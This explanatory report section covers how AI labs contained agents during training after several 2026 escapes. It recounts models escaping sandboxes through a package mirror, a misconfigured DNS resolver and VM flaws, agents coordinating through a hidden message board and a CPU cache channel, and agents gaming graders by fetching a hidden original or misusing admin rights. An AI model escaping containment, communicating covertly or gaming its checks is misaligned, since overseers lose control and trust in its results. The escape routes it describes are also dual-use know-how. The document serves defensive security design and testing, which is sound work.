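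The repair failed so quickly partly because it left the mirror's position unchanged. The mirror still served many untrusted workloads, which could call it and leave text there, and it was still connected to the internet. The agents needed a new flaw to get out, but they could use the same kind of route. This is better evidence against relying on patches than the two-day interval alone, which could have been bad luck.

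This is still one case, and an unusually hard one for a patch. After an outage, OpenAI had to prepare the patch in about a day. The agents that got around it also came from a model that, according to OpenAI's report, had been in training while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the mirror. Some of that model's training runs had rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. A model that has learned in training that a service is worth attacking will probably try it again sooner than one that hasn't, so the same patch might have lasted longer against a model without that history.

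The mirror was removed alongside other emergency measures on 20 July, such as the block on ExploitGym and the denial of outbound access. Any of these might have prevented another escape for a while even with the mirror still running, so it is unclear from this case how much removal contributed. Removal does still help in principle, because an agent cannot exploit flaws in a server it cannot contact.

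Two months later an agent found a way out through a shared service that OpenAI had kept. Nearly every networked program uses DNS, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. A workload sends the name to a resolver, which may ask other servers for the answer, so the resolver can contact machines that the workload cannot. On 20 September a model in training exploited a misconfigured resolver. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models.

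A DNS resolver has at least three of the four properties, but it is easy to leave off a list of shared services because it seems part of the network itself. A cluster with no internet access needs to translate only its own internal names. A resolver that has a fixed list of those names and cannot forward queries to other servers would do this without providing a route out of the cluster.

Anthropic has also retired shared internal services, but the three incidents it reported in July began in a third party's test environment, so they are not a second test of whether removing them works.

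### The offline environments of October 2026

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes a broader replacement. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said that its frontier models now train without a live connection. They instead use an "offline world", a large store of indexed web pages in which they can practise searching, browsing and using applications. Agents still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, but none of these connects to a live website. Agents may communicate only where OpenAI has authorized it.

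The offline world applies read-only snapshots to the web. A cache that fetches live pages uses its own internet connection on behalf of its callers, so it can become a confused deputy. A store of saved pages avoids this risk because it has no internet connection for callers to use. For example, an agent can fill in a form on a saved copy of a shopping site without sending anything to the shop. Many workloads may still share the store, so OpenAI has to prevent them from changing its pages or leaving text where other workloads can find it.

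OpenAI's policy became stricter over the autumn. Under the policy in its August report, high-risk workloads could not access the internet directly or indirectly and could use only a cached service, but other research workloads could be allowed live pages case by case. By October, no frontier model had live access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet.

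The September escape is a reason for some caution here, because the offline world already existed when it happened. According to OpenAI's statement, the model got outside it through the misconfigured resolver. Saving copies of web pages removed the need for a live connection, but it could not guarantee that no other program in the cluster had one. OpenAI strengthened the containment and resumed frontier training on 1 October.

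Replacing the live internet with saved pages also limits what a laboratory can train and test. Saved pages go out of date and cannot respond in every way the real sites would. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some evaluations still need it. Many of its recent models are meant to power agents that browse and use applications for people, so the difference between saved and live pages matters to the product. According to Engadget, OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not explained what those safeguards would be.

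Full physical separation would go further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that it would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). OpenAI's arrangement still lets staff work from elsewhere, but code and data then have to enter the cluster and results have to leave it, so some services must remain at its edge.

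### The case for central services

Engineers have good reasons to like shared services. OpenAI introduced its package mirrors partly for security and partly to make installation more reliable. A single server is also quick to repair, and OpenAI blocked the known weak paths within about a day of the July outage. Central records help investigators too. METR could study more than 70,000 messages and files because they were all on one board. Many private mirrors would have scattered such records, but they would also have prevented the board from forming.

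Most of these advantages come from central management, which does not require a single running server. A laboratory can maintain and patch one template for its mirrors and start a fresh copy for each run. The copies can send their logs to a collector that the workloads cannot read or alter. A private mirror's log also shows which workload made each request, which was harder to tell from OpenAI's central mirror because so many workloads used the same credential.

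More copies mean more chances to miss an update, but each missed update does less harm. Suppose each server has a 1% chance of missing a critical patch. If each of 1,000 workloads has its own private mirror, about ten mirrors will stay unpatched. Only the workload that a mirror serves can exploit it, and that workload gains almost nothing by taking it over if the mirror has no extra access. If all 1,000 workloads share one mirror, there is a 99% chance that the flaw is patched for all of them and a 1% chance that they are all exposed to whichever workload exploits it first.

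A more practical objection is that full copies take up a lot of storage. A thousand copies of a 200-gigabyte package collection need 200 terabytes. A host can avoid most of this by keeping one read-only copy on its disk for all its containers to use. The containers then share files again, but they can't write to them, and they have no shared running program to attack except the operating system, which they already share.

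The strongest objection to removing shared services is that a cluster cannot work without some of them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that red-team agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services and used them to gain limited forms of internet access. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened network restrictions and told the suppliers. These are among the weaker remedies, but OpenAI could not use the strongest, removal, because the cluster needed the services.

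A laboratory can still remove some of the properties that make shared services dangerous. A log collector can accept entries without returning any, and store them locally until a separate program that the workloads cannot reach collects them. Metrics are mostly numbers, so a relay can accept a fixed set of measurements and discard any other text. This narrows the channel, but an agent can still send a signal by varying a number. Authentication is harder to restrict because services constantly have to check who is calling. If they keep a local copy of the public keys needed to check tokens, most checks require no outside connection, but a service may keep accepting a stolen key until it updates its copy.

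## Trust boundaries between a workload, its host and the network

A laboratory that has to leave a connection in place, as OpenAI did for metrics, logging and authentication, can put a trust boundary across it. A trust boundary separates parts of a system that have different levels of trust, with a check on every crossing. It works only if the designers know every route across, the check covers all of them, and nothing on the less trusted side can change or disable the check.

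OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which the boundary between two environments was not fully enforced. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The designers meant it to interact with the environment holding a hidden copy only by sending inputs and observing outputs. The agent found that it could also write files into that environment, and it used this to obtain the original, which it submitted as its answer. The grader rewarded the submission, so training reinforced the behaviour. An interface that accepted only test inputs would have blocked the file writes.

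A sandbox is an environment enclosed by a trust boundary. Many trust boundaries have no sandbox on either side. For example, a signature check forms a trust boundary between an image registry and the hosts that run its images. A network segment is a group of machines that can reach one another directly, and its edge is a trust boundary only when a gateway there inspects the traffic. A company perimeter is a single trust boundary around everything the company owns. Systems inside it tend to accept requests from each other because those requests come from inside the perimeter.

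### Zero trust

Perimeter defenses suit research clusters poorly because the likely intruder starts inside. The main alternative is zero trust, set out in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under zero trust, no caller is trusted because of its place on the network or because it belongs to the company. Each service bases access on the caller's proven identity and other evidence, such as the condition of the caller's machine, and grants it for one session only.

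NIST divides access control between a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which sits in the path of the traffic and opens or closes the connection. Behind the enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, where all parts of the system are trusted equally. Designers try to make this zone as small as possible. For OpenAI's package mirror, that would have meant putting separate enforcement points in front of the packages and the administrative functions.

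A zero-trust system still requires trust in the component that decides which requests to approve. NIST lists subversion of this decision process as a threat, and an intruder who controls the process can approve any request.

### Containers, kernels and virtual machines

Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, the core of the operating system, such as opening files, providing memory and sending network traffic. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and all the containers on a host send theirs to the same kernel. Linux can limit a container's use of the processor and memory and block selected system calls, as The Stack, a technology news site, explains. But a flaw in how the kernel handles a permitted call may give an intruder control of the whole host, including every other container on it.

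gVisor reduces this risk by handling many system calls in a separate program before they reach the host's kernel. An intruder may then need one flaw in gVisor and another in the host. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a reference architecture for running AI agents on Kubernetes, notes that gVisor slows programs that make many system calls.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine, and processor features keep the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. An intruder who compromises the guest kernel controls only that virtual machine and must still get through the hypervisor to reach the host. OpenAI chose micro-VMs, according to The Stack. Micro-VMs emulate less hardware than ordinary virtual machines, so they contain less code in which an intruder could find a flaw.

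Small virtual machines add little overhead. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a machine running Amazon's micro-VM software starts its application in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory. For 1,200 sandboxes, this comes to about 6 gigabytes, although the guest kernels and their files need additional memory. Podala Narasimha suggests keeping a pool of sandboxes ready, which hides most of the remaining delay. Each sandbox in that design serves one session, has no credential for the control plane and cannot change its own system files. Deleting the sandbox after the session also removes any notes one run might have left there for the next.

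Intruders can escape from virtual machines too. Engadget reports that OpenAI's red-team agents found flaws that let them escape the virtual machines meant to isolate them from the host. A laboratory should therefore assume that a hacking test may compromise its host, and should keep sensitive workloads on other machines. Using separate machines also closes the channel that those agents created through a processor's cache, because programs on different machines do not share a cache.

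Rights inside the virtual machine also matter. In another training task from OpenAI's report, an agent had to make a post on a locally hosted social media site show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had full administrator rights over the machine and used them to change the time. Giving the browser only ordinary rights would have blocked that route but left the task impossible.

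### Graphics processors and fast interconnects

Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the calculation in training, make isolation harder because they were designed for speed. A GPU can read and write the host's memory directly, without the kernel handling each transfer. Computers have a component that limits which memory each device can access, but administrators have to configure it correctly for every GPU assigned to a virtual machine. GPUs also have their own firmware and memory, so the host has to reset them between workloads.

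Large training runs connect thousands of GPUs through networks that let one machine write directly into another's memory. This traffic bypasses the kernel and any firewall running in it, so the network hardware has to enforce separation by dividing machines into groups that cannot reach one another.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) distinguishes trust boundaries around a process, a virtual machine and a GPU, and warns that a boundary around one does not automatically cover the others. For example, data moving between the processor and the GPU may cross a boundary even if the model runs in a protected environment.

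Confidential computing uses hardware to protect a workload from its host, so that even someone who administers the machine cannot read the workload's data. This is useful to a company that runs an agent with customers' secrets on a rented computer. A laboratory that distrusts its own model needs to protect the host from the workload instead. Confidential computing could make that harder, because it would hide some of the workload's activity from a monitor on the host.

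The simplest precaution is to keep untrusted code away from GPUs. Most evaluations allow this, because the model runs on separate servers and its sandbox needs only ordinary processors. It is harder with an agent that does AI research, because its task may be to write code for GPUs. The laboratory can give such an agent whole machines in an isolated group, but this leaves some capacity unused, since an agent that needs two GPUs on a machine with eight leaves six idle.

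### Outbound traffic, denied twice

A firewall can allow all traffic except to destinations known to be dangerous, or block all traffic except to approved ones. Blocking by default is much safer against an intruder who will look for a destination nobody thought to block. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default as part of the security effort it began in April.

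Podala Narasimha explains the value of this with an idea that Willison popularized and Meta developed into its "Agents Rule of Two". An agent's session is most dangerous when it combines exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and the ability to communicate externally or change things. Removing any one of the three reduces the harm. In a cyber evaluation, the laboratory already treats the model's own output as untrusted, so it has to restrict sensitive access and external communication.

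OpenAI's August redesign restricts network access for high-risk workloads at both the sandbox and the cluster. The sandbox's list of approved destinations can be short because it applies to one workload with known needs. The cluster's list must cover many more workloads, but it still applies if an intruder takes over the host and removes the sandbox's rules. Both layers also limit which internal systems the workload can reach.

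The second layer helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first layer's. If both layers deliberately allow a destination, adding more layers of this kind will not block it.

Approved lists are hard to keep short. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Each researcher may have a good reason to ask for another exception.

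The lists are also hard to write. Outside services often change their IP addresses, so Podala Narasimha recommends rules based on names. To apply such a rule, a firewall needs the name's current addresses, which it usually gets from a DNS resolver. The firewall's decisions then depend on the resolver, which becomes part of the trust boundary.

OpenAI also monitors the connections it has approved for signs of intrusion, data theft and unusual volume. A fixed limit on volume would protect very large secrets, since copying a one-terabyte model through a connection limited to one gigabyte a day would take 1,000 days. It would not protect a short key or stop an agent from asking an outside website for help.

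### Mutual authentication between services

Mutual authentication requires both ends of a connection to prove their identity before they exchange any data. When someone opens a bank's website, by contrast, usually only the server proves its identity, by presenting a certificate to the browser. In mutual TLS, the most common method of mutual authentication, an internal authority issues each service a signed certificate containing the service's name. When two services connect, each checks the other's certificate and verifies that the other holds the matching private key. They then encrypt the connection.

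Mutual authentication lets a secrets store refuse a workload that impersonates the control plane, and lets the control plane check that it is not sending requests to a false secrets store. Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Each service also needs rules on what each caller may do, because a valid certificate establishes only who is calling.

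Mutual authentication alone does not solve the confused deputy problem. If a workload tricks the package mirror into calling another internal service, that service receives a valid certificate from the mirror and may accept the request.

Podala Narasimha addresses a similar problem, in which someone with few rights asks a powerful agent to act for them. A gateway exchanges the person's token for a narrower one that names both the person and the agent, and the service allows only what both may do. If the person may read projects A and B, and the agent may read B and C, the request succeeds only for B. A laboratory could apply the same rule to a workload and its mirror, so that the mirror could obtain from other internal services only what the workload itself was entitled to request.

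### Rules that no workload can change

Firewalls and hosts enforce rules that the control plane sets, so an intruder who can change those rules or add new routes does not need to defeat the firewall. The load balancers that OpenAI's agents created on 19 July could have served as such routes. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new outbound paths.

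Kubernetes can apply network rules to workloads according to their labels, which are short descriptions such as "evaluation" or "training". A program with permission to change a workload's labels can therefore change which rules apply to it, even without permission to edit the rules. A program with permission to start new workloads can similarly choose which rules apply to them, unless the control plane restricts the labels it can assign.

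In Podala Narasimha's design, agents have no network route to the Kubernetes control plane. They send requests through a gateway to separate tool servers, which hold the necessary credentials. The control plane also checks the contents of requests, because Kubernetes roles are too coarse for some restrictions. A role that lets an agent change the number of running copies of a program, for instance, cannot stop it from choosing zero. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives an example policy that prevents agents from reducing a program to zero copies, deleting it, or altering programs that belong to the control plane. The control plane enforces this policy itself, so the policy still applies if an agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway.

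The design assumes that the control plane, the host's kernel, the gateway and the service that issues identities are trustworthy. A laboratory cannot rely on that assumption, because OpenAI's agents gained control of a host and administrator rights over a cluster in July. OpenAI's more demanding aim is that even a fully compromised cluster should have few or no paths outward. The outermost firewall therefore has to take its rules from an account that the cluster's administrators cannot use, since an intruder with their rights could otherwise open the firewall.

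### Three designs compared

| Boundary | OpenAI | Anthropic | Podala Narasimha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests | gVisor or a small virtual machine for code that agents write |
| Outbound network | Separate restrictions at the sandbox and the cluster, and no live internet in frontier training | Denial by default on computing clusters | Denial by default, with exceptions for DNS, a gateway and named hosts |
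| Between services | Isolation, restriction or replacement of services that workloads can still reach | Mutual verification of identity | Mutual TLS, and only those rights that user and agent share |
| Control plane | No power for workloads to change their own network limits | Automated review of changes to infrastructure code | No network route from agents, and checks on the contents of requests |

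Podala Narasimha designed the architecture for agents that help run Kubernetes clusters, and was mainly concerned about outsiders who hide instructions in what the agents read. OpenAI and Anthropic also have to contain models that misbehave without an outsider's help. The designs are similar because a firewall restricts an agent's connections in much the same way whatever the agent's reason for making them.

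Anthropic acknowledged that the evaluations behind its July incidents relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants several layers, including clear limits in the prompt, verification that the sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene in real time. It also recommends phrasing the limits as instructions, for example by telling a model not to use the internet rather than telling it that there is no connection. Claude models had been told there was no connection when one was open, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

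Such instructions are worth giving, but they are not a trust boundary, because the model can act against them. Podala Narasimha's first principle is that every control must work even if an adversary fully controls the agent. Anthropic's monitoring comes closer to meeting this principle. When a classifier detects an attempt to probe or escape the environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This checks actions at the boundary, although a classifier will miss some attempts that a fixed rule would stop.

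Evidence that these designs work is limited. Podala Narasimha matches ten classes of threat to controls meant to stop them and works through four attacks on paper. This can identify threats that no control covers, but not controls that fail in practice. The paper reports no measurements of attack success rate or slowdown, though it proposes experiments that could provide them.

Anthropic used automated monitors to examine transcripts of recent internal evaluations of pre-release models, and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources. It did find that models had used various configuration mistakes, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The monitors may have missed an escape, so the more informative result is the mistakes, which suggest that a well-designed boundary can easily have gaps once people have configured it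 many times.

### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI's redesign failed in this way less than five weeks after its post of 18 August. On 20 September, an internal research model found the misconfigured DNS resolver and gained limited internet access during a training run. Agency reports carried by EdexLive (*Rogue AI threat*) and NDTV (*OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*) give the date as 2 September, but OpenAI's own statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, gives 20 September. The later date also fits the 11-day pause reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, since training resumed on 1 October.

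By September, OpenAI had introduced stronger sandboxes and separate layers of network control, and built its offline copy of the web. But workloads need a resolver, so both network layers probably allowed traffic to it on purpose. If the resolver can pass queries to the outside, information can leave the cluster even when both layers work as intended. OpenAI had missed a transitive path, the same kind of mistake it made with the package mirror.

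One workload and a configuration mistake were enough to reach the internet, despite the August requirement that no single compromise should be enough to do so. The requirement was sound, but OpenAI had only started to implement it that month. Requiring two barriers also does not help if both have the same exception.

Podala Narasimha's architecture could fail in the same way. It lets agents contact the cluster's DNS service, so an administrator using the architecture would also have to restrict the resolver.

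During the pause that followed, OpenAI tightened network restrictions, patched software, and had teams of agents search for further weaknesses. The cluster-wide perimeter that OpenAI described in November surrounds both the sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges and the virtual machines around the workloads. Of these three layers, the perimeter does the most to prevent a repeat of the September escape, because it should also apply to the resolver and every other shared service. A misconfigured resolver inside such a perimeter can still forward a query, but the perimeter stops the query from leaving the cluster.

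OpenAI also changed how it defines containment. In a passage EdexLive quotes, the company says it draws a strict boundary around the resources an agent may use and designs the infrastructure to enforce it against sustained and sophisticated attempts to escape. Under this definition, any route across the boundary is a fault, even if nobody thought to prohibit it.

Monitoring worked better than the network controls. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was much better than in May, when agents kept using the message board for weeks after staff saw it. Still, an agent that sends one request every ten seconds can send 108 in 18 minutes, so a quick alert can prevent a long intrusion but may come too late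 to protect a password.

### What makes two layers independent

The monitor could catch what the network controls missed because it did not depend on them. It examined the model's internal activity, reasoning and use of tools, and a faulty resolver affects none of these. Two layers are independent if no single fault, mistaken change or stolen credential can defeat both. A laboratory can check this by listing what each layer depends on and looking for items on both lists.

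A sandbox firewall might depend on the host's kernel, the cluster's control plane and the research infrastructure team. The cluster's outer gateway might depend on a different program, a separate cloud account and the security team. These dependencies don't overlap. But if one file generates the rules for both the firewall and the gateway, both depend on that file, and a single wrong line in it could open both.

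Using different software protects against a flaw in one program, but different programs often share components. OpenAI's red-team agents found a way to exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains, attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, including some that use Node.js, Bun or Envoy. Node.js and Bun run JavaScript programs, and Envoy passes traffic between services. A laboratory with an Envoy gateway and a monitoring tool built on Node.js might have considered them independent defences, but the flaw could have compromised both. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February without knowing that it was a security problem. They did not release a new version then, so promptly installing every official release would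 not have removed the flaw.

Having different administrators for the sandbox and the cluster protects against one person's mistake or compromised account. A researcher who loosens a sandbox rule for an urgent experiment should not be able to loosen the cluster's rule as well. This separation achieves little if the cluster's administrators approve every request or copy the sandbox's list of exceptions. They should check what each exception allows, including what the permitted service can itself contact. Checking this for the resolver might have revealed the September gap.

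Giving each layer different credentials stops an intruder from disabling several layers with one theft. The cloud store that OpenAI's agents read in July held credentials for both the mirror and the security sensors, so one theft could have helped an intruder take over a service and interfere with the system meant to detect the takeover. The credentials that control the outer firewall belong in a store that nothing in the cluster can read, and people should not use them from machines in the cluster.

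If a laboratory cannot do all of this at once, it should probably separate credentials first. This costs much less than running two firewall products, which staff have to learn and patch separately, and it protects against something that has already happened. Separate administrators come next, because configuration mistakes caused both the September escape and Anthropic's July incidents. Different software would have helped less in these cases, and it would not have solved the problem with OpenAI's package mirror, since another product with the same access would probably have had its own flaws.

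Monitors can also fail together with the systems they watch. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that a pilot review had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. If an agent can switch off its monitor from inside the sandbox, the laboratory should not count that monitor as a separate layer.

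## Testing whether the boundaries hold

A laboratory that has separated its layers has to keep checking that the separation holds, because the cluster changes every day. OpenAI traced some of its accidental gaps to several seemingly unrelated changes. Reviewers who look at one change at a time will usually miss such gaps. Suppose an engineer lets evaluation workloads send measurements to a metrics service, which is harmless because the service has no internet access. Later, another engineer, who believes that only staff use the service, lets it download updates from an outside site. Together, the two changes may give every evaluation workload a route to the internet.

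Fifty changes in a week make 1,225 pairs that could interact, and nobody will review them all. Instead, after each change, a program can recompute everything each workload can reach. The program doesn't have to identify which changes interact, because it examines the cluster state that results from all of them.

### Invariants that a program can check

A security invariant is a statement about a system that must always hold. A usable invariant specifies where an intruder starts and what they must not be able to reach, so that a program can check whether it holds. "Evaluation workloads are isolated" is too vague to test because people could disagree about what would violate it. Here is a testable invariant for each of the three measures.

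| Measure | Invariant | Check of the configuration | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | No account can read unreleased weights more than an hour after its last approval | List every account that has this right and compare the list with the approval records | Try to read a dummy weights file with an expired grant |
| Removal of shared services | No workload can read anything that a workload in another run wrote | List every service and disk that two runs can both use, and look for write access | Write a random string in one run and search for it from another |
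| Trust boundary | No evaluation workload can reach the internet, even if an intruder controls one of the services it can call | Compute the reachable set from every workload and from each of those services | Try to contact an outside server that the laboratory owns, and watch that server for any sign of contact |

The exact wording of an invariant matters because one that covered only direct connections would have held throughout the escape of 20 September, which went through a DNS resolver. The checking program should also read the rules from the running firewall rather than its configuration file, because the file won't show changes that someone has since made by hand.

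### What each kind of test can find

Configuration checks use few enough resources to run before every workload starts, and the control plane can block any workload that fails one. They find open network exits, excessive rights and outdated software, but not unknown flaws in correctly configured programs.

An automated probe is a small program that runs inside an ordinary workload and tries a fixed list of forbidden actions, perhaps every hour. It can catch a rule that looks correct but has no effect, though it tests only the routes its designers thought of. Each probe should also try a permitted action. Otherwise a broken network connection, which blocks everything, would count as a pass.

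A decoy credential looks like a working key but gives no access. No legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to use it strongly suggests an intruder. Suppose Hugging Face had added four decoys to the secret that held 136 keys. An intruder who tried 20 of the 140 at random would have had about a 46% chance of using a decoy, or about 78% with ten decoys. But an intruder who only copies keys sets off no alarm, and one who can recognise decoys will avoid them. The absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that a boundary has held.

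Staff can also deliberately use a decoy and time how long the run takes to stop. Stopping a run can take much longer than detecting the problem. In September OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape quickly, but the training run continued until about two and a half hours after the first forbidden connection, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026).

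Models that attack the environment under supervision can find unknown flaws and combine weaknesses that look minor separately. This is the most expensive kind of test described here and the only dangerous one, because a model that succeeds has escaped the environment.

### OpenAI's red-teaming campaign

OpenAI reduced that danger by running its attacks on purpose-built, isolated copies of its research infrastructure. It ran the campaign after the September escape and published the results on 23 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) describes the setup. Teams of cooperating agents worked in parallel and tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. Some agents used GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which OpenAI had not yet released, and others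 used an internal frontier model. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents about possible weaknesses. In some tests it also assumed that the inner layers had already failed, so an agent started outside its sandbox, beyond the monitors and in full control of its host. This is a good way to test an outer layer, because if every agent had to break the sandbox first, most might never reach the outer firewall, and its flaws would stay hidden.

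The agents found weaknesses in every area they attacked:

- **Virtual machines.** Agents combined software flaws to get from a small virtual machine to its host.
- **Services with some internet access.** In one test that assumed a compromised host, the firewall trusted an approved connection without limiting what the agent could ask for over it. The agent used it to make a metrics service contact an outside address, as The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports.
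- **Network rules.** Misconfigurations let through requests that OpenAI meant to block.
- **Hidden communication.** Besides the processor's cache, agents exchanged signals through shared storage, processor time and a store of certificates in OpenAI's offline copy of the web.

The last of these channels shows that a replacement for a shared service can also be a shared service. But the hidden channels are less alarming than they sound, because in most of these tests OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a method, and most of the channels were slow.

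OpenAI reported flaws to the maintainers of several open-source isolation projects, including gVisor, which it had already used in 2024. Besides the patches and tighter network rules, it added monitoring to detect models that try to collaborate, according to Engadget. It has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming and plans to test its systems for monitoring and stopping runs. Red-teaming is now also part of the safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) that OpenAI uses to decide whether training and evaluation may proceed.

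OpenAI says, in a statement carried by The Tribune, that none of the routes to the internet its agents found was both trivial to use and invisible to its monitoring. This narrow claim does not rule out hidden routes that take some effort, or easy routes that the monitoring would detect. The latter are tolerable only if someone stops the run quickly. The Straits Times reported in October that METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes that followed their separate pilot review.

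Red-teaming a copy of the cluster is more useful for finding flaws to repair than for measuring safety. An agent with source code and a head start may find flaws that an ordinary workload never would, so the number of flaws found probably overstates the immediate danger. But the test also misses any mistake made on the real cluster after it was copied, so the live system still needs configuration checks and probes.

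### The disclosure of the Brotli flaw

Some of the weaknesses the agents found were in software that much of the internet uses, so OpenAI could not deal with them alone. The most serious one it has disclosed was in the compression tool Brotli and scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The fix has been public since 27 February. The Google engineer who made it described it only as a way to detect invalid data earlier, according to iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js*.

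OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires staff to validate each flaw, have a security engineer review the report, and tell the maintainers privately first. Public disclosure usually waits for the maintainers' consent. Node.js published its advisory on the Brotli flaw on 21 October and credited two members of OpenAI's security team. Brotli's developers released corrected versions at about the same time. Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026) reports that the security company ELLIO had recorded attempts to exploit the flaw on the open internet by 26 October, so everyone else had about five days to install the fix.

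The repair was also easy to apply incompletely, because many programs contain their own copy of Brotli, and updating the system's copy leaves the others unchanged. A configuration check has to look for these copies inside container images and confirm that running workloads have restarted with the corrected version. A vulnerable copy is exposed only if an attacker can get the program to decompress hostile data. In a research cluster, a service that decompresses files from workloads meets that condition.

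### Anthropic's unverified boundary

OpenAI had to search hard for most of these weaknesses, but testing the boundary that failed in Anthropic's evaluations would have required only a simple check. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, its models did not have to break out, because a partner's test environment had been left connected to the internet.

In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) criticised the company for taking so long to discover this. He writes that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's questions indicate that the partner was Irregular, which later assessed GPT-6 Astra. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from these environments and who was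 responsible for reading them, and complained that Anthropic had not answered.

Network logs would have been the obvious place to look, because traffic leaving a sealed environment is suspicious whatever the model believes. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A transcript shows what a model thought and did, which may look normal if the model believes it is in a simulation. According to Casar, one model correctly reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

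AISI's experience in the same month supports this. OpenAI reports that AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, during an evaluation with OpenAI's models, and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detection. AISI had an advantage because it had deliberately allowed internet access and so had reason to watch the traffic.

Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and also to have the model under test try to defeat it. The model should first examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the test closely, and the environment should have no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic wants lengthy testing before it begins.

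Partners should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, since agents facing a broken task often look for another way to complete it. Every prompt must name the permitted targets and actions. In one of the July incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, so a name alone may not be enough to identify the target. During the run, a monitor given these limits should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model crosses one.

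These rules would probably have prevented the July incidents, because a single attempt to contact an outside server would have revealed the open connection. Their weakness is that partners carry out the checks themselves. Anthropic asks each partner for a commitment, but its post describes no audit. Anthropic could require partners to send the result of an automated probe before it gives them access to the model.

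### What a clean result proves

According to Casar's letter, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. If each of the three incidents was a single run, about one run in 47,000 contained an incident, and a random sample of 300 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

If an escape occurs in each run with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For n = 300 and p = 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A laboratory that sees no escapes in 300 runs can therefore be 95% confident that the escape rate is below about 1%. For n runs without an escape, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n.

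| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound on the escape rate | Escapes in 10,000 later runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

The true escape rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 1%. At 1%, the laboratory should expect about 100 escapes in its next 10,000 runs. To be confident of having none, it would need millions of clean tests, which is seldom practical.

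Even these bounds hold only if the laboratory notices every escape and the runs are independent. If its monitors miss half of the escapes, 300 apparently clean runs can show only that the escape rate is below 2%. Three hundred agents that share discoveries in ten teams of 30 amount to ten trials, and ten clean trials give an upper bound of about 26% per team. The scale of OpenAI's campaign is therefore hard to interpret, because a token count measures how much work the agents did, not how many independent attempts they made.

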